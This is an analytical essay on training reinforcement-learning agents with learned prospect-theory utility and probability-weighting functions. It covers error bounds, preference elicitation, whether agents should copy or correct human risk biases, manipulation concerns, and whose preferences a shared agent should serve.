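Lepel and Barakat compared their gradient method with the older one on grids of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 9 × 9 squares. The older method did worse as the grid grew, while the gradient method continued to perform well. The formula should give this advantage because a larger grid means more parameters to adjust.

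Their other comparisons concern behaviour, and some reveal little about w. In one, the agent chooses between a sure loss of 2 and an even chance of losing 5 or nothing, and they repeat the test with gains. An agent with an exponential utility function takes the sure option both times, while the CPT agent gambles only with the losses. But with the exponent they used (0.6), u produces this pattern without any distortion. In another test, the CPT agent is more willing than the exponential one to enter a square that pays 1,000,000 with a 1% chance and otherwise costs 1,000. Lepel and Barakat partly attribute this to the overweighting of small probabilities. However, the square is worth about 9,000 on average, so an agent with no distortion might well enter it too.

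Two tests isolate the effect of w. In the first, the agent can take a sure 1 or gamble on an even chance of 1.5 or nothing, and w gives half of all weight to the best 10% of outcomes. Always playing safe has a CPT value of 1.00, always gambling 1.08, and gambling 20% of the time 1.19. The trained agent came close to this mixture, and its error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. In the second test, Lepel and Barakat used three different distortion functions to train an agent that buys and sells electricity for a home with solar panels and a battery. The cautious function gave the best results on bad days, the adventurous one the best on good days, and the neutral one the highest average.

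Training can also get stuck if a strongly cautious w discourages exploration. This happened in a simulated city where central roads are fast but prone to jams. Lepel and Barakat had to reward the agent for varying its actions and, on the larger grid, to train it without distortion first.

Prashanth and colleagues had tested the older method on traffic signals, using the delay under fixed-time signals as the reference point for each delay. In 100 test simulations, the policy trained on the CPT value had the highest CPT value, followed by one trained with u but no distortion, then by one that minimised the average delay. This shows that the optimiser works, but not that travellers would prefer the result, because the score used the 1992 parameters and no travellers gave their opinion.

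### How errors in u and w reach the policy

Suppose that all returns are gains with utilities of at most M, and that the agent uses a learned function ŵ instead of the true w. The CPT value is an integral over z from 0 to M, and at each z the integrand is off by at most the largest gap between the two functions. So

$$|\hat{J} - J| \;\le\; M \cdot \max_p |\hat{w}(p) - w(p)|.$$

Losses add a second term of the same form, with their own utility bound and their own gap.

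An error in u works differently. Because the learned û is also increasing, every outcome keeps its rank and therefore its weight πᵢ. The error in the CPT value is then the sum of πᵢ[û(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ)]. The weights on gains add up to at most 1, so this can't exceed the largest error in u. A researcher may only know that u is accurate on average, though, and the average error can grow. If L is the steepest slope of w, each πᵢ is at most L times the outcome's probability, and

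$$|\hat{J} - J| \;\le\; L \cdot \mathbb{E}\,|\hat{u}(X) - u(X)|.$$

For example, suppose û is wrong by 10 units for the best outcome, which has a 1% chance, and correct for all the others. The average error is 0.1, but the 1992 formula gives the best outcome a weight of 0.055, so the CPT value is off by 0.55.

If the estimated CPT value of every policy is off by at most E, the policy with the highest estimate is at most 2E worse than the best policy. With returns of up to $100 and a learned w that is never off by more than 0.02, E is about 1.15, so the agent loses at most 2.3 units of utility, or about $4 for a policy worth $50.

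That is tolerable, but M grows with the stakes. A one-in-a-million chance of $1 million is worth about $69 under the 1992 formula and about $1,900 under Prelec's with η = 0.65. Both formulas become infinitely steep as the probability approaches 0 (and also as it approaches 1), so no finite L covers them:

| Probability | Slope of w, 1992 formula | Slope of w, Prelec's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
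| 10% | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 1% | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 8.6 | 9.9 |
| One in a million | 130 | 1,050 |

Steepness also makes the CPT value harder to estimate from simulated runs. Prashanth and colleagues proved that if the slope of w is bounded, halving the error takes at most about four times as many runs. If w rises near zero like a power of p, their bound depends on the exponent, and with the 1992 exponent of 0.61 the bound is about ten times as many. Prelec's function rises faster near zero than any power of p, so their bound doesn't cover it, even though they list it as an option.

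The gradient depends on the slope of ŵ, which can differ greatly from the slope of w even when the two functions are close. For example, a staircase approximation with steps of 0.01 is never off by more than 0.01, but its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps. An agent could use it to compare finished policies fairly accurately, but the training gradient would be zero, so training would never start. Some standard methods for fitting increasing curves produce such staircases.

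Straight ramps are a milder case. A single ramp from 0 to 0.19 over the first 10% stays within 0.05 of the 1992 function, but its slope at 1% is 1.9 instead of 3.1. That lower slope would cut the extra credit for a $100 run by 40% in the earlier example.

Lepel and Barakat's theorem assumes that w has a bounded slope, which excludes both of their example formulas. As a practical alternative, they suggest approximating w with straight pieces, and do so in several experiments. This stabilises training but also determines how much rare events count. On the ramp just described, a one-in-a-million event gets less than a hundredth of the weight it gets under the 1992 formula. A designer who chooses the ramp for numerical reasons should therefore check whether the task includes such events.

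### Learning first or learning jointly

The simplest procedure is to estimate u and w from someone's choices, fix them, and then train the agent. The bounds above apply directly, and other researchers can check the functions before training begins. But the questions may cover the wrong prospects. For example, a researcher who asked only about probabilities between 5% and 95% may later discover that the best policies differ only in a 0.5% risk.

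Joint training, which Lepel and Barakat suggest in an appendix, could address this, but it must update u and w only to better explain human choices, and use the CPT value only to update the policy. Otherwise, training could raise the CPT value without improving the policy, for example by doubling u or putting all the weight on the best return.

Under that restriction, the main benefit of joint learning is that the researcher can use the policy to choose questions. The researcher trains a policy on rough estimates, finds the prospects on which the leading policies differ, asks the person about those, and retrains. For example, if γ could be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7, a 5% chance of $100 is worth between $8 and $12. If the agent's alternative pays $20, every plausible γ leads to the same decision, and further questions about γ would waste the person's time. If the alternative pays $10, the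 decision depends on γ.

### Eliciting a distortion function and then optimising it

Liu, Liu and Wei (2026) built both stages of the learn-first approach in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their objective is a distortion riskmetric, which scores a random loss by distorting its cumulative probabilities and then averaging. Examples include the loss that a portfolio exceeds only 10% of the time, the average of the worst 10% of losses, and the gap between a high and a low percentile. Their distortion function, h, need not be increasing, unlike w.

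The first stage searches a fixed list of candidate functions, 19 in the experiments, for the one that best fits a person. It starts by treating all the candidates as equally likely. In each round, the person sees tables of the possible losses from two portfolios and picks one of the portfolios. The algorithm usually chooses the pair of portfolios that best distinguishes between the two leading candidates, but 1% of the time it chooses a pair to distinguish between two random candidates.

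After each answer, the algorithm multiplies the probability of every candidate that agrees with the answer by 0.55, multiplies the others by 0.45, and rescales. A single mistaken answer has little effect, because it changes the odds between two candidates by a factor of at most 1.22. The update doesn't depend on how much the portfolios differ. The method therefore doesn't need an exact model of noise, but it also doesn't account for mistakes being less likely when one option is much better.

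Liu and colleagues tested this on simulated people. Even when these people's answers matched their preferences only 60% of the time, the algorithm identified the right candidate after about 100 questions. When the true function wasn't on the list, the algorithm chose a similar one. For example, it classified someone who cared about the average of the worst 5% of losses as caring about the average of the worst 10%.

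In those cases, the probability of the wrong candidate still converged to 1. A probability near 1 therefore shows only that a candidate fits better than the others on the list, and a researcher needs held-out questions to check whether it fits well. Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on the effect of such errors, similar to the one for w above, but it can be very loose. For one of their example portfolios, with losses between −10 and 13, confusing the worst 5% with the worst 10% changes the score by about 1, but the bound is 16.5.

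Their theorem about the speed of learning is looser still. It guarantees that the probability of the right candidate approaches 1 exponentially fast. But the proof relies on the random questions that pit the right candidate against a given rival, and with 19 candidates only about one question in 17,000 does so. With the settings from the experiments, the theorem guarantees nothing useful until the person has answered more than 100 billion questions. The evidence that 100 questions are enough comes from the simulations.

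In the second stage, an agent trades the S&P 500 index over ten days. One neural network chooses the trades, another estimates future rewards, and a third estimates the distribution of final losses. The score is a sum of estimated percentiles, each multiplied by the increase in h over a small interval. This calculation uses differences in h, not its slope, so it would work even if h were a step function.

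However, the printed algorithm gives every run with the same starting state the same final reward, whatever the agent did, so this reward can't show which trades were good. The only other reward is a penalty for being below the initial wealth during the run, and it is the same for every risk metric. Liu and colleagues report sensible differences between the trained policies. For example, an agent concerned with the worst 5% of losses buys in fewer situations than one concerned with the worst 10%. If the code follows the printed algorithm, those differences need another explanation.

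They tested the two stages separately, so no agent in the experiments acted on preferences that the first stage had elicited. The framework also leaves out a large part of CPT:

- It has no utility function, so the second $1,000 always matters as much as the first.
- It has no reference point, and therefore no loss aversion and no separate distortion functions for gains and losses.
- None of the 19 candidates has the inverse-S shape that most experiments find, although the general definition would allow one.

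Because it has no reference point, the framework can't represent a choice that reverses when every outcome falls by the same amount. With the 1992 functions, a person prefers a sure $2 to an even chance of $5 or nothing. If every outcome is $5 lower, the same person prefers an even chance of losing $5 or nothing to a sure loss of $3. Under any distortion riskmetric, subtracting $5 from every outcome lowers both scores by the same amount, so the choice stays the same.

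### Copying or correcting

Whether an agent should use the learned distortion function w depends partly on its purpose. An agent that predicts people's behavior, such as a self-driving car predicting what other drivers will do, should model their distortions, whatever the cause. The dispute is about agents that act for people or advise them.

One argument for copying human distortions is that a person's attitude to risk is theirs to choose. Lepel and Barakat describe an agent that helps a physician treat chronic pain. It prescribes opioids when pain is far above the patient's reference point, and moves away from them as the risk of dependency grows, because the patient overweights rare catastrophes. A patient may dread an overdose far more than its probability seems to warrant, and an agent that ignored this would not follow the patient's wishes.

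Prashanth and colleagues also argue that inflating small probabilities protects against errors in the agent's model. In their example, one stock gains $10,000 with an estimated probability of 0.001, and another gains $11 for certain. If the true probability is 0.002, the first stock is better, and an agent that overweights small probabilities will have picked it. But overweighting helps only if the model underestimates the chance of the large gain. With linear utility and the 1992 distortion function, the agent would still pick the first stock if that chance were one in 70,000, even though the stock would then gain only 14 cents on average.

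*Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) takes the opposite position. It uses prospect theory to describe how people answer questions, and expected utility to decide what to recommend. On this view, probability weighting and loss aversion are biases that make measurements of utility inaccurate. The analyst removes their effects from the answers, then combines the corrected utilities with undistorted probabilities. This approach is easier to justify if, as Oprea argued, much of the apparent distortion comes from difficulty with the calculation.

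Correcting for the distortions also requires knowing w at fewer probabilities. To recover u, the analyst needs w only at the probabilities used in the questions, but an agent that copies w needs it at every probability its policies produce, including the rare ones where the estimates are worst.

The two approaches can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a person faces a 1% chance of losing $10,000, and an agent with the 1992 functions must decide whether to buy full insurance for $150. No outcome is a gain, so λ does not affect the decision.

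| How the agent evaluates the risk | Highest premium it would pay |
|---|---|
| Learned u and w (copying) | $255 |
| Learned u, undistorted probabilities (correcting) | $53 |
| Average loss | $100 |
| Logarithmic utility of total wealth of $50,000, undistorted probabilities | $111 |

The copying agent buys the insurance and the correcting agent doesn't. The correcting agent would refuse even a premium of $80, which is less than the average loss. The learned u flattens for large losses, so without the overweighting of small probabilities to offset this, the agent gambles on losses. Removing w is therefore not enough to make the agent's decisions sensible. The designer also has to decide whether the shape of u for losses reflects what the person wants or is another effect of judging outcomes from a reference point.

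Copying the learned functions is also ambiguous, because an agent can apply them to each risk or to the total. Suppose the person faces 100 independent risks of this kind. An agent that judges each risk separately would pay up to $255 per policy. An agent that applies the same u and w once to the total loss would pay only about $97 per policy, because losing something is no longer a rare event. At $150 per policy, the first agent would buy the insurance and the second wouldn't.

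### Letting people review their functions

A third option is to show people what their answers imply and let them decide what to keep. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker propose their numerical corrections for cases where an analyst can't resolve the biases in an interactive session. People would find it hard to judge a value of γ, so the agent should describe decisions instead. It could tell the person that their answers imply they would pay up to $255 to insure against an average loss of $100. It could add that 100 policies at $150 each would cost $15,000, while going without them would cost $10,000 on average and more than $15,000 about 26% of the time.

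If someone still wants the insurance after seeing both descriptions, that is a better reason to copy the preference than their original answers were. If they change their mind, that is a reason to correct it, and their revised decisions become new data for fitting u and w.

The review's weakness is that it also has to present the gamble in some way, and presentation changes choices. Showing the total over 100 policies makes insurance look expensive, while describing a single household ruined without it would make it look cheap. A designer can reduce this influence by describing the gamble in several ways and checking whether the person's decision stays the same. If the decision changes, the person may have no settled preference for the agent to follow.

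### Reinforced bias and manipulation

Lepel and Barakat warn that learning u and w from data could reinforce undesirable biases. The agent's own recommendations could do this. Suppose an investment agent learns that a client overweights small probabilities, so it mostly offers them stocks with a small chance of a large gain. The client accepts some of them, and the agent records each acceptance as further evidence for the same w. To detect this, the agent has to keep offering some choices that it didn't select using the learned functions.

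They also warn that others could use such models to manipulate people. A seller who knows that a customer values a 5% chance of $100 at $10 can sell that chance for $9 and make an average profit of $4. An insurer who knows the functions in the example above can charge $250 for cover that costs $100 to provide. With individual estimates, a company could set a different price for each customer, just below the most that person would pay. It could also describe an offer as a gain or as an avoided loss, whichever makes the person more likely to accept.

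The same estimates are useful to an agent working for the customer, which could point out that the price is far above the average payout. Lepel and Barakat call for calibration, validation and transparency about the model's assumptions. Those measures would catch a badly fitted w, but a manipulator benefits from an accurate one, so preventing manipulation also requires limits on who can access the functions and what they may do with them.

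### Whose functions to use

If each person has their own portfolio, each can have their own agent, although pooling information across people will pull the estimates for unusual clients towards the average. A traffic signal has to serve everyone. Prashanth and colleagues add up the CPT values of the routes, weighted by the share of travellers on each, and use the same u and w for every route.

If each person had their own utility function, such a sum would depend on the arbitrary unit of each person's utility, because doubling one person's u doubles their influence on the total. Setting everyone's utility of one dollar to 1, as the power formula does, is no fairer. Suppose an agent can give $100 to someone with α = 0.88 or $150 to someone with α = 0.6. The utilities are 57.5 and 20.2, so the agent chooses the smaller gift only because the first person's exponent is higher.

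Adding certainty equivalents instead of utilities would avoid the problem of units, since everyone's would be in dollars or minutes. The agent would then give the $150 to the second person. But this method treats a dollar as equally important to everyone, rich or poor, which is a moral judgement that data on risky choices can't supply. Averaging people's parameters may produce functions that describe nobody.

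An agent may affect people who never answered any preference questions. The owner of a delivery robot can reasonably decide how much risk of a late parcel to accept, but a collision would injure a pedestrian who has a different attitude to the risk of being hit. Learning the owner's w more accurately doesn't give the owner the right to decide how much the danger to the pedestrian counts.
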